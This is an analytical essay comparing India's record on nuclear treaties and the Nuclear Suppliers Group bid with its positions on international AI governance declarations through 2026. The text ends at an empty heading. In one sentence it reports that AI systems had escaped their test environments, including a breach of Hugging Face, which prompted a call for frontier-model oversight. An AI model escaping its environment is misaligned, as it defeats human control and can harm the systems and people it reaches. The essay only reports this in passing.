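Many members wanted to agree on criteria for all applicants outside the NPT before considering any of them. The United States resisted this, and in June 2016 Daryl Kimball complained that it had refused even to consider such proposals over the previous month, according to the Arms Control Association's *Experts Call on Nuclear Suppliers Group Not to Bend the Rules* (2016).

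India wanted the NSG to judge it on its own record. Pakistan and China asked for "non-discriminatory" criteria, a term India had used for decades in arguing against the NPT. India replied that the two countries were not comparable. Pakistan's leading nuclear procurement agent had run the network exposed in 2004, and unlike India, Pakistan had not separated its civilian and military facilities or signed an Additional Protocol. A commentary in South Asian Voices, however, describes Pakistan as "equally-credentialed" and says the country-specific approach favours India.

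The group's members could have applied the same criteria to India and Pakistan and still admitted only India, for example by setting conditions on past exports or safeguards that India met and Pakistan did not. But India had reasons to avoid negotiations over common criteria. The Wire explains that India found being put on the same footing as Pakistan galling. New criteria might also have included duties that India had refused, such as signing the test ban treaty.

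Some Indian writers have since become more open to membership criteria. Parekh (2026), in *India’s Quest for Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)*, suggests judging applicants on their proliferation record, testing policy and nuclear security, and dropping the NPT as a factor. This test would apply to every applicant but would clearly favour India.

China's conduct makes its appeal to principle less convincing. When it joined the NSG in 2004, it said it would complete nuclear projects in Pakistan that it had already agreed to. It later announced several more reactors there and claimed that the old agreement covered them, although Pakistan has no exemption from the NSG's requirement of full safeguards. Sood concludes that China used the NPT argument to protect its status as Asia's only recognised nuclear-weapon state. This is plausible for China, but the smaller countries that objected had no such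 status to protect.

### Grossi's nine conditions

After Seoul the group asked Grossi, who later became head of the IAEA, to look for a compromise. On 6 December 2016 he circulated a draft with nine commitments for applicants outside the NPT. The Arms Control Association published the text in *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation*. The table compares the nine commitments with what India had already done.

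| Grossi's condition | India's position at the time |
|---|---|
| Strictly separate civilian and military nuclear facilities | Separation plan published in 2006 |
| Declare all current and future civilian facilities to the IAEA | Declaration filed in 2009; India decides what counts as civilian |
| Have a safeguards agreement covering the declared facilities | Signed in 2009 |
| Have an Additional Protocol covering them | In force since 2014, but much narrower than the standard version |
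| Keep items supplied by NSG members out of unsafeguarded facilities | Already promised for supplies under safeguards |
| Commit not to conduct any nuclear test | Voluntary moratorium only |
| Describe its plans for supporting the CTBT | Treaty not signed; the draft did not require signature |
| Work towards the total elimination of nuclear weapons | Long-standing Indian policy |
| Join a consensus on the merits of another applicant from outside the NPT | Kerry had told members that India would judge other applications on merit |

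The Arms Control Association called this an extremely low bar, because India could claim to have met it already. Every existing member of the group had signed the CTBT, but the draft asked the applicant only to describe its intentions. Under the draft, if a country tested a nuclear weapon, the group would consult and might then suspend trade with it or end its membership. Japan had just obtained stricter terms in its nuclear agreement with India, under which a test would automatically suspend cooperation.

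India might still have objected to the condition on testing. It had always called its moratorium voluntary and unilateral, but under the draft it would have committed not to test, with no such qualification. Indian negotiators could have accepted this as a restatement of existing policy, as they did with similar language in 2008, or rejected it as a test ban in practice. The NSG never agreed on the draft, so India did not have to choose.

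Pakistan objected too. A foreign ministry spokesman called the reported terms "clearly discriminatory", according to the Arms Control Association's *Export Group Mulls Membership Terms* (2017). The complaint had some basis, because even if Pakistan met all nine conditions and joined, it would need a separate exemption, which India already had, before it could import reactors. The ninth condition would have stopped India from vetoing Pakistan for purely political reasons, but India could still have opposed Pakistan on the merits.

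### The bid since 2016

The discussions produced no agreement. During the 2019 plenary in Kazakhstan, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman told reporters in Beijing that the members should first find a "non-discriminatory" plan for applicants outside the NPT. "So, there is no blocking of India," he added, according to The Wire. But China's insistence on settling a plan first kept the NSG from reaching the question of India's membership.

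Pressure to settle India's bid then faded. American officials told Hibbs that India's interest in early admission had receded during Donald Trump's first term, and that India did not strongly press the Biden administration to revive the bid. By late 2024, the group's participants felt no pressure from India or China to decide quickly. Jordan and Namibia had also applied to join in the meantime.

India could wait for membership because it already had the waiver. Hibbs doubts that membership would give it much better access to uranium, equipment or foreign reactor projects. The group could revoke the waiver only by consensus, so any member friendly to India could block the move. India still lacks recognition as a member and a vote on the group's rules.

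The application was still undecided in July 2025. In June 2026, during a visit by Modi, Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to India's membership, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. The article presents this as support, but the phrase falls short of an explicit promise to back admission.

### How much does China's presence explain?

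India applied to all four regimes with much the same export controls, and each regime decided by consensus, so neither factor mainly explains why only the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not admit it.

| | MTCR | Wassenaar Arrangement | Australia Group | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's relevant record | Missile export controls aligned with the regime's | Control list being aligned with the regime's | Party to both weapons bans; chemical stockpile destroyed | Follows the guidelines; nuclear-armed outside the NPT |
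| Role of the NPT in admission | Not required | Listed "where applicable" | Not required | One of five factors |
| Reported opposition to India | Italy, over an unrelated dispute | None known | None known | China and at least six others |
| China | Outside; has applied | Outside | Outside | Member since 2004 |
| Result | Admitted in 2016 | Admitted in 2017 | Admitted in 2018 | Undecided |

All four regimes decide by consensus, so any member could block India, but a rule they share cannot explain why the results differed. The most likely explanations are China's membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the NPT's larger role there. Bauer, Brockmann and colleagues suggest in *The export control regimes*, the following year's edition of the SIPRI survey, that China's absence may have made it easier for India to join Wassenaar and the Australia Group. The NPT's smaller role in those groups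 could have had the same effect.

The NSG approved a waiver for India in 2008, when China was already a member and India was already outside the NPT, so neither fact made agreement impossible. According to Sood, President Hu Jintao declined to take a call from Manmohan Singh, but after President Bush called Hu, the Chinese delegation said it would stay away from the final meeting. By 2016 China was stronger and more willing to object openly. India was also asking for more, since membership would give it a permanent veto.

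Austria, Brazil, Ireland, New Zealand, Switzerland and Turkey, the other six governments reported as opponents in Seoul, all belonged to the MTCR, which admitted India three days after the Seoul meeting ended. Any of them could have blocked that admission. They were evidently willing to have India in an export control regime, so their doubts in Seoul, which China's rivalry with India does not explain, probably concerned the NSG's connection to the NPT.

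It is less clear whether the six would have held out without China. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland also resisted the waiver in 2008 but gave way under American pressure. They might have given way again in 2016 if China had stepped aside, perhaps in return for tougher conditions than Grossi's. But Sood thinks that Obama and Modi had less influence over the doubters than Bush and Manmohan Singh had in 2008. China's opposition was enough to block India, and it was probably the main reason the bid failed that year.

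Even if China dropped its opposition, India might not be admitted now. Hibbs reports that several important suppliers in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific do not support admitting India at present, including some that officially favour it in principle. India's conduct in the three regimes it joined has added to their doubts. One official told him that "India has been difficult" inside them, but gave no details because the proceedings are confidential. Western governments also criticised India's decision, soon after it joined the MTCR, to produce a longer-range cruise missile with Russia. This evidence is thin, but it suggests the three admissions have helped India's case less than India hoped.

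If China had belonged to the other three regimes, it might well have tried to keep India out of them. But its objection would have been harder to justify, because it could not have presented NPT membership as a prerequisite. It would have had to object on openly political grounds, as Italy did for less than a year before giving up.

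## What best explains the record: principle, security, status or bargaining?

China's opposition explains much of what happened to India's NSG bid, but not why India wanted to join or why it had earlier refused two treaties. The four main explanations of India's own choices are that it objects to unequal rules, that it protects its option to build and test nuclear weapons, that it wants the great powers to recognise it as an equal, and that it trades restraint for technology. Most scholars combine several of these, but each can be tested against the cases.

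### Objection to unequal rules

India says it has refused the NPT and the CTBT because they create an unfair hierarchy, according to ISDP's *After the India-US Civil Nuclear Agreement* (2022).

The complaint has some academic support. Oates (2023), reviewing *Ascending Order*, a book about the status of rising powers, argues that such countries may want a just international order as much as security or standing. He points out that each country in the book attacked the principles behind the institutions it faced, as well as its own exclusion from their leadership.

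If principle drove India's decisions, we would expect it to accept rules that bind everyone and refuse rules that favour a few, even when doing so harmed its interests. We would also expect it to have little interest in joining select groups on special terms.

India's proposals are fairly consistent with this. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN notes that since 1982 India has proposed a resolution for a binding convention against any use of nuclear weapons. India also supports negotiating a "non-discriminatory" treaty to end the production of material for bombs, which is close to the universal halt in production that Trivedi proposed in 1967. But these proposals have required India to give up little so far. A ban on use would leave its arsenal intact, and it can go on producing material until a treaty exists.

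India's votes are harder to explain by principle. In November 2024 it abstained on a UN resolution whose main aim it shared, the elimination of nuclear weapons within a set time. *India's EoVs delivered at the 79th UNGA First Committee* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2024) attributes the abstention to the resolution's references to the NPT, the CTBT and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The last of these imposes the same duties on all its parties, so India cannot be objecting to it because of unequal duties.

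### Protection of the nuclear option

Kennedy, in *India's Nuclear Odyssey*, links India's interest in the bomb to how much protection it could get from others. He argues that in the 1960s and 1970s India sought and received support from the superpowers against China, which made building a bomb less urgent. This support was implicit, as Jha had failed to get a written guarantee in 1967. India created an undeclared arsenal in the late 1980s, as Soviet backing weakened and Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi's diplomatic initiatives failed. It developed a more open capability in the 1990s, after it had lost its outside support.

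Kennedy's account fits the timing of India's opposition to the CTBT well, since India turned against the treaty when it no longer had a superpower behind it. India's refusal to sign the NPT is a little harder to explain, because by the same account its diplomacy was working at the time. But an implicit promise of protection can lapse, and by signing India would have given up its fallback, the option to build nuclear weapons.

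A book review in India's World describes newer research that contradicts Kennedy's account of the early years. According to this research, Indian leaders then expected any war to be mainly conventional, and the failure to get guarantees did not fundamentally change their view. The 1974 explosion was a political and technological demonstration. Indian leaders assessed Pakistan's nuclear programme very differently, because they saw Pakistan as a rival that had long tried to change the region's borders and balance by force.

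George Perkovich, whose *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999) is a standard history of the programme, argues against treating security as the main explanation. Thomas Simons summarises Perkovich's account in *Nuclear Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000). In that account, two forces pushed India towards the bomb. One was the elite's desire for standing after colonial rule, and the other was a "strategic enclave" of scientists and publicists who campaigned for it. Four things held India back: a wish to appear morally superior to the nuclear powers, reluctance to involve the military, the expense, and possible penalties from other countries.

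Perkovich's best evidence that strategy was not the main motive is the decision to test in 1998. A handful of BJP leaders made it soon after the party came to power, without consulting other parties or conducting the strategic review they had promised. If strategy had mattered most, he reasons, they could have waited for the review and still tested before the CTBT was expected to take effect in late 1999.

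This evidence helps explain the timing of India's tests more than its refusal to give up the option by treaty. Simons also reports from the book that Indira Gandhi authorised a test in 1982 or 1983 and then cancelled it, and that Vajpayee did the same during his brief first term in 1996. Leaders who repeatedly consider a test and decide to wait value being able to test, whether they want the bomb for defence, prestige or votes.

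The security explanation is therefore strongest in a narrow form: Indian governments refuse agreements that would end their ability to build, test or keep nuclear weapons, and are flexible about the rest. Perkovich gives a reason to expect this to last. In a passage that South Asian Voices quotes, he argues that acquiring nuclear weapons changes a democracy's politics so much that removing the original threat is not enough to make the country give them up.

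### Recognition as an equal power

Rohan Mukherjee's *Ascending order* (2022) offers the most developed theory of status. (He is not the Mukherjee who was India's foreign minister in 2008.) He argues that rising powers want wealth, security and equal standing with the great powers, and that their behaviour towards an institution depends on two of its features.

The first feature is openness, which LSE Review of Books' *Q&A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order* (2023) defines as how easily a newcomer can become one of the institution's leaders. The UN Security Council is closed to new permanent members with a veto, while the International Monetary Fund is somewhat open because it ties votes to economic weight. The second is procedural fairness, or how equally the institution treats the rising power and the great powers. Oates explains that the theory predicts a different strategy for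 each combination of openness and fairness.

| | Fair procedures | Unfair procedures |
|---|---|---|
| **Open leadership** | Cooperate | Try to change how the institution makes decisions |
| **Closed leadership** | Try to widen the criteria for leadership | Challenge the institution |

The NPT belongs in the bottom right corner because its cut-off date closed the upper group and only the lower group had to accept inspections. The theory correctly predicts that India would attack the treaty.

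Kate Sullivan de Estrada and Nicola Leveringhaus study a different kind of status, the reputation of a responsible nuclear power. In *Between conformity and innovation* (2018), they argue that China and India have both sought this reputation since the 1990s, partly by conforming to accepted norms and partly through their own forms of restraint. Writing in The Wire, they describe India's NSG bid as a contest between the two countries' claims to it. China bases its claim on having joined the NPT and signed the CTBT, while India cites its record of not spreading nuclear technology, which it contrasts with China's help to Pakistan. They don't treat status as the only motive, and also mention India's access to civil nuclear trade and its lack of any say in rules that could affect its nuclear industry.

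Other scholars emphasise status in explaining particular episodes. Frey calls the struggle for international recognition one of the pivotal forces behind India's quest for the bomb. Ji, in *A path to NSG*, interprets India's NSG application as an attempt to gain the status of a veto power.

Status is difficult to refute as an explanation because it can account for almost anything. Refusing a treaty can show independence, and joining a group can show acceptance. India's 1998 nuclear tests can even be counted as both a loss and a gain of status. Perkovich thinks India lost international status by testing, whereas a 2016 commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS dates India's shift from "emerging" to "rising" power to the period after the tests. Both could be right, since the penalties came first and the recognition later.

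### Bargaining over technology

The last explanation, bargaining, is more an interpretation of the 2008 deal than a theory. India could offer export controls and access to its nuclear facilities, while suppliers could offer uranium, reactors and licences. If bargaining explains the record, India would accept restraint when it values the technology more than the freedom it gives up, and it would get better terms as other countries come to want its market and friendship.

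The nuclear agreement with the United States fits this, but the bargain was more than commercial. Mistry's later book, *The US-India Nuclear Agreement*, draws on 40 interviews and declassified cables, and pays particular attention to domestic politics in both countries. The Arms Control Association's review of the book, *When Strategic Optimism and Nonproliferation Collide*, notes that much of the expected trade had not materialised more than nine years after the joint statement of July 2005. This suggests that the benefits India gained were largely political, though it does not show that India was indifferent to trade, since governments can misjudge a market.

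### Testing the explanations against the cases

| Case | Unequal rules | Nuclear option | Recognition | Access to technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, refused | Fits: five states keep rights that others lack | Fits: India would have had to renounce the bomb | Fits: India could never enter the upper group | Fails: India went without most nuclear trade for decades |
| CTBT, refused | Partly fits: the effects were unequal, but India backed a ban before 1995 and offered to join after its own tests | Fits: India refused while it lacked test data and softened afterwards | Partly fits: duties were equal, but negotiators changed the text for China and not for India | Says little: the treaty offered no technology |
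| Chemical Weapons Convention, joined | Fits: all holders must destroy their stocks | Fits: mustard gas had little military value | Partly fits: equal standing, but an embarrassing declaration | Fits: outsiders face trade restrictions |
| 2008 waiver, accepted | Fails: an exception for India alone | Fits: the weapons programme stayed closed to inspectors | Partly fits: recognition, but not as a nuclear-weapon state | Fits: India could buy reactors and uranium |
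| MTCR, Wassenaar and Australia Group, joined | Mostly fails: India joined groups it had called unfair | Says little: membership left India's nuclear weapons alone | Fits: India gained a seat and a vote | Partly fits: easier licences, but no right to buy |
| NSG bid, undecided | Fails: India resisted common criteria for applicants | Says little: India already followed the guidelines | Fits: India wanted a vote and equal standing | Weak: the waiver already allowed the trade |

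Status fits the most rows at least partly, while the nuclear option fits four of them easily but explains little about the regimes. The two are hard to separate because they would usually lead India to the same decision. *A Roundtable on Jayita Sarkar, Ploughshares and Swords* (Rotter, Allison and colleagues, 2023) discusses a history that stresses security where the scholar Itty Abraham had stressed status. Rotter sees no need to choose between them.

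The 2008 waiver helps to separate these explanations, because it gave India less status than it wanted but protected its weapons programme by leaving it out of the deal. The Carnegie Endowment complained that India had become the first "legitimate" nuclear-armed state outside the NPT, with many of the treaty's rights and none of its responsibilities. Inside Story likened the American agreement to picking India for the team. Yet India ranked below the five nuclear-weapon states, since it accepted permanent inspections while they could end theirs.

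In 9DASHLINE's *In Conversation with Dr Rohan Mukherjee* (2023), Mukherjee says that the great powers treated Japan as an equal at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, and that Japan made significant military concessions to keep that status. India has made no comparable concession with its nuclear weapons. Its leaders may never have received a good enough offer, but recognition has so far never persuaded them to give up a nuclear capability they wanted.

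The most plausible explanation is that India refused commitments that would have closed off its option to have nuclear weapons, and that it sought most of what it did to gain status and access to technology. Principle shaped its arguments and probably some of its early proposals.

### Why did India join groups it had criticised?

India called the export control regimes neo-colonial, then spent years trying to join all four. This is the part of the record that is hardest to reconcile with the view that principle came first.

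One can reasonably argue that India was consistent in opposing the export control regimes and later joining them. It had objected to rules that other countries wrote and applied to it, and membership gave it a part in writing them. Three of the regimes also admitted India on conditions it could meet, whereas no amount of good conduct could have made it a recognised nuclear-weapon state under the NPT.

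If India had mainly wanted fair rules for everyone, common criteria for joining the NSG should have appealed to it. Instead, it asked to be judged on its own record. Rohan Mukherjee told 9DASHLINE that India now seeks the same privileges as the great powers, which leaves little room for solidarity with other excluded countries. In his view, India still criticises the great powers' double standards but is now strong enough to press its own claim without speaking for the rest of the developing world.

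India's complaint about inequality may therefore have been sincere in the 1960s and become narrower as the country grew stronger. India now seems to object mainly to arrangements that keep India itself in the lower group. That objection is hard to distinguish from a concern with status.

### The climate convention as an outside check

India's climate diplomacy shows that India does not object to every division of states into groups. Miller and Sullivan de Estrada's *Continuity and Change in Indian Grand Strategy* studies Indian foreign policy through two cases, climate diplomacy and nuclear nonproliferation.

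The UN climate convention of 1992 gives countries "common but differentiated responsibilities". Industrialised countries, listed in an annex, must take the lead in cutting emissions. Richer countries on a second list must help pay for action in poorer ones, and the convention says that how far developing countries meet their commitments will depend on that money and on transfers of technology. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 went further by setting binding targets only for industrialised countries.

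India was on neither list, joined both agreements and defended the division for years. The convention therefore divides countries by status, as the NPT does. In 1997 the United States Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound rich countries without also setting commitments for developing ones.

The climate convention puts heavier duties on countries that have already emitted the most, while the NPT puts them on countries without nuclear weapons. India's acceptance of the first and rejection of the second could reflect a consistent principle that those with the most should carry the most. Self-interest would also explain both positions, since India had lighter duties under the climate convention and would have had heavier ones under the NPT. The comparison shows only that India does not insist on identical duties for all countries.

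India later accepted a looser division between rich and poor countries. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, every country sets its own climate target, though rich countries are still expected to lead. India had taken a similar approach to nuclear inspections in 2006, when it insisted on choosing which reactors to open to inspectors.

### Which features separate what India accepted from what it refused?

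Six features of an agreement seem relevant, and some separate the nuclear and export control cases better than others.

- **How the agreement draws the line between states.** India refused a line drawn by a past date and accepted criteria that it could meet. But the CTBT puts the same ban on every party, and India refused that too.
- **What the most advanced states must do.** The chemical convention made Russia and the United States destroy their stocks, while the NPT and the CTBT let the nuclear powers keep theirs. The waiver and the regimes put no new limits on the nuclear powers' arsenals, though, and India still wanted them.
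- **Whether India can move up.** The NPT gave it no way to do so, and the CTBT would have preserved the other powers' lead in test data. The three regimes made India a full member, and the waiver moved it part of the way.
- **Whether India has a vote.** India followed MTCR and NSG rules for years without one, so it does not insist on a vote before it complies. It does try to get one later.
- **What access India gains.** Everything India accepted brought some benefit in trade or technology. The NPT also offered access to civil nuclear technology, which was not enough.
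- **Whether the agreement touches a capability India wants for defence.** The two treaties it refused did, and the arrangements it accepted did not. No other feature on the list divides the cases so cleanly.

India seems to resist legally binding commitments mainly where they would affect its weapons. Sullivan de Estrada, in *India and Security Norms in the Liberal International Order*, describes India as supporting nuclear restraint while resisting binding commitments and hierarchy that would limit its autonomy. But India has accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is binding and intrusive, and a safeguards agreement that does not let it withdraw a facility on its own.

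### How much can so few cases prove?

The clean division on defence is partly circular. It depends on the claim that India did not want its mustard gas, and part of the evidence for that claim is that India was willing to destroy the gas. Almost all of the agent was in bulk containers rather than shells, which is some separate evidence, but nobody can measure how much Indian commanders valued it.

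Chance is also a bigger problem than it looks. Suppose we count the three regimes as one case, because India joined them so close together, which leaves five. If a feature were present or absent in each case by the toss of a coin, it would match India's pattern of acceptance and refusal with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. With six such features, the probability that at least one matches perfectly is

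1 − (31/32)⁶ ≈ 17 per cent.

Counting all seven agreements as independent reduces the risk of a misleading match to about 5 per cent. The true risk is higher than either figure, because anyone who draws up such a list already knows what India decided and will tend to choose features that fit.

In *India's Nuclear Bomb*, a review of Perkovich's history, Rathjens (2001) found the evidence about India persuasive but thought it hardly justified general claims about why countries build nuclear weapons. He thought those claims would have looked weaker with China, Israel or Pakistan as the main example. A forecast about India alone avoids some of this problem, but it still assumes that Indian governments will treat other technologies as they treated nuclear weapons.

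A better test would be an offer that made India choose between status and its nuclear option, such as full NSG membership in return for a legally binding promise never to test again. If India accepted, the case that status best explains its record would be much stronger. Grossi's 2016 draft came close to such an offer, but the group never agreed on it.

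## What has India accepted and refused in AI diplomacy so far?

India has not yet had to choose in AI diplomacy between gaining recognition and avoiding a legal limit on a capability it wants, a choice that Grossi's draft came close to posing. The AI texts it has signed are political declarations with no legal force, so signing them required little of India and is weaker evidence than its ratification of the binding Chemical Weapons Convention. A missing signature is even harder to interpret, because a government may have disagreed with the text, lacked time or not been invited.

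| Date | Text | India | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Both signed |
| December 2023 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Voted against | US in favour; China abstained |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | Signed | US only |
| September 2024 | Seoul blueprint on military AI | Did not endorse | US only |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Signed, as co-chair | China only |
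| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Signed, as host | Both endorsed |
| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Not among the first signatories | Neither |
| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI safety and security | Not among the listed signatories | Neither |
| November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration on supply chains | Signed | US only |

In this table, India signed only agreements that the United States or China also joined. That could mean India avoids agreements that neither AI power supports, but the table has only nine entries, and some were large gatherings that almost everyone joined.

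### The summit declarations

Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where India signed a joint declaration. Organiser's *India, 27 other nations and EU sign first international declaration* (2023) quotes the signatories' resolve to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior technology minister who represented India, said his country looked at AI in terms of openness, safety, trust and accountability. The signatories agreed that the most capable models pose particular risks, so India accepted that some AI systems deserve more scrutiny than others. But the declaration set no limits on models and gave nobody the right to inspect them.

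The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, went slightly further. In a ministerial statement, India, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed to work on identifying thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. India thereby endorsed the idea behind a threshold-based obligation, although the ministers did not set numerical thresholds or attach any duty to crossing them.

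Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the third summit with President Emmanuel Macron in Paris in February 2025. Its emphasis had moved from dangerous models to access. Its statement called for narrowing digital divides and for AI that is open, inclusive and sustainable. India and China signed the statement, while the United States and Britain declined. Modi told the summit that governing AI also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent and data are scarcest.

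India then hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. The initiatives it listed, such as a charter on spreading access to AI resources, were voluntary. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, published in The Indian Express, counts summit declarations among the texts that supply "vocabulary without obligation". The lack of obligation helps explain how the United States and China could both endorse this one.

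India helped run the Paris and New Delhi meetings, so their texts are good evidence of what it wants to discuss but not of what it would accept from others. The Bletchley and Seoul texts are better evidence of that, because other governments led the drafting and concentrated on risk. India signed both, but neither required it to change anything at home.

### The UN, BRICS and China's proposed organisation

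In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first full meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. The Assembly acted without a vote, so India was part of the consensus. The panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue hosts discussions, but neither can impose rules on governments or companies, and both exclude military uses of AI.

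India took a similar line in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia, Brazil and South Africa. In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the group's leaders issued a statement on AI governance that put the UN at the centre and stressed the needs of developing countries. Chinese diplomats use much the same language. At the Security Council in September 2026, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date", according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

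China has also proposed its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which it announced in Shanghai in July 2025. The Indian Express article says that many developing countries find the offer attractive. India and China evidently agree that the UN should lead. But China used its membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to keep India out, which gives India a reason to be cautious about an organisation that China founded and in which it would start with the most influence. This is an inference from the nuclear record, not an Indian statement about the new organisation.

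### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published a short appeal for oversight of the most capable models. It followed several cases of AI systems escaping their test environments, including the breach of the software platform Hugging Face in July. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text, which has three requests:

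1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

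The third is the closest any of these texts comes to an arms control agreement. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds, all of which governments would still have to negotiate.

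Press counts of the signatories vary. The Finnish list has 22 names covering 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Hindustan Times counted the 22 leaders, while The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* counted Singapore, the EU and 19 other countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day. France is not on the Finnish list, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that it had not signed.

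India is not on the list either. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) named it among the absentees, along with the United States, China, Britain, France and Japan, but gave no reason. The Call was open to later endorsement, but the Indian Express article published after the White House's 29 September accord with AI companies still listed India as absent. The article treated the absences as telling but did not explain India's.

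Several explanations are possible, and the list of signatories helps to test them.

India may have chosen not to sign the Call to avoid crossing President Trump, who told the UN that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. But Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed it and have since joined India and the United States in an agreement on AI supply chains. Signing evidently did not prevent good relations with Washington, though India may have judged its own position more delicate.

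The mix of signatories weakens the case that India stayed off the list because it distrusted a Western project. Germany, Canada and the Nordic countries featured prominently, but South Africa, Kenya and Kazakhstan also signed, and South Africa and the Emirates both belong to BRICS. India would not have been the only large developing country on the list.

Støre's comparison with the IAEA might have reminded Indian officials of the inspections they resisted for decades. But India has sat on the agency's board since the 1950s and accepts safeguards on the facilities it chose to list. Indian officials would probably find an "IAEA for AI" easier to accept if it also let each government choose what to open to inspectors.

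India may have let the date pass because it had not decided what it wanted from AI oversight. Britain's example makes this plausible. Stanciuc notes that Britain had not signed, even though its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's G20 presidency.

None of these explanations has direct evidence behind it, and all of them could be partly true. It is best not to count the absence as a refusal unless India publicly rejects the institution or votes against a formal proposal for it at the UN.

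### Two declarations in November

Britain, France and Japan stayed off the September list but did not oppose oversight. On 9 November all three signed a declaration that cites the Call with approval. Macron had gathered about 50 participants by video, and his office, the Élysée, published the text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

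The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to retain the ability to shut the models down, including during training. Governments and companies would also share warnings of serious incidents. Under the text, national authorities would oversee safety standards. The signatories would explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" might help with incident reports, but the text does not revive the idea of a new international institution.

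The Paris text is arguably easier for India to accept than the September text, because it would not let foreign officials inspect Indian facilities. India did not sign it, but that is weak evidence of refusal. *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, lists leaders from eight countries besides France at the meeting, and India's is not among them. The report does not say whom Macron invited. Of the 20 countries on the first list for the September Call, 15 are also missing from the Paris list, including Germany, Australia and Singapore. Al Bayan named only six state signatories and said that others could still join. The Dutch government's list had three more.

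India did sign a different text that month, the San Francisco Declaration, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. The declaration came from Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and the minerals needed to make them. Besides India and the United States, the signatories were Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They called the protection of these supply chains a "shared endeavour" and planned five working groups, including one on security and resilience.

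Pax Silica is a selective group that coordinates policy on sensitive technology outside the UN. Fu had criticised it at the Security Council in September as one of the "exclusive small circles" that force countries to pick sides. India made a similar complaint about the export control regimes in the 1980s, before it joined three of them. It joined Pax Silica near the start and can help shape its rules. India's membership shows that it will join a small group of partners on AI without waiting for a universal agreement, but the declaration is about supply and investment more than safety, so it does not show what limits India would accept on its own models.

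### Autonomous weapons and other military uses

India has been most openly resistant to diplomacy on AI in weapons. In December 2023 the General Assembly passed Resolution 78/241 on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report. It passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. India voted against it, along with Belarus, Mali and Russia.

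The request was only for a report, so India probably voted against it more because of the forum than the content. India has long argued that autonomous weapons should be discussed under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty framework in Geneva whose members had been discussing them for years. An Indian ambassador, Amandeep Singh Gill, chaired its expert group on the subject in 2017 and 2018. The group works by consensus, so India can block any ban there, whereas it has only one of 193 votes in the General Assembly, which decides by majority. When the Assembly voted in December 2024 to hold informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, India abstained.

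India had a particular reason to care about this difference because its veto in Geneva had failed to stop the nuclear test ban in 1996, when Australia took the text to the General Assembly. Moving talks on autonomous weapons from Geneva to New York opened the same route around an Indian veto. Critics of the Geneva talks would answer that the consensus rule is why those talks have not produced a treaty.

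India also did not endorse the "Blueprint for Action" from the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024. REAIM is a series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. About 60 governments endorsed the non-binding document, which said, among other things, that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it either. India's lack of endorsement alone does not show whether it disliked the nuclear passage, the forum or the prospect of stricter rules later.

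This contrast between civilian and military AI matches the nuclear record fairly well. India endorsed general statements about civilian models, much as it accepted inspection of civilian reactors, and resisted when the subject was weapons it might want. But in the nuclear cases India refused legal duties, whereas Resolution 78/241 and the REAIM blueprint imposed none. India may be resisting earlier this time, before anyone has drafted a treaty.

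### Which nuclear-era arguments have returned?

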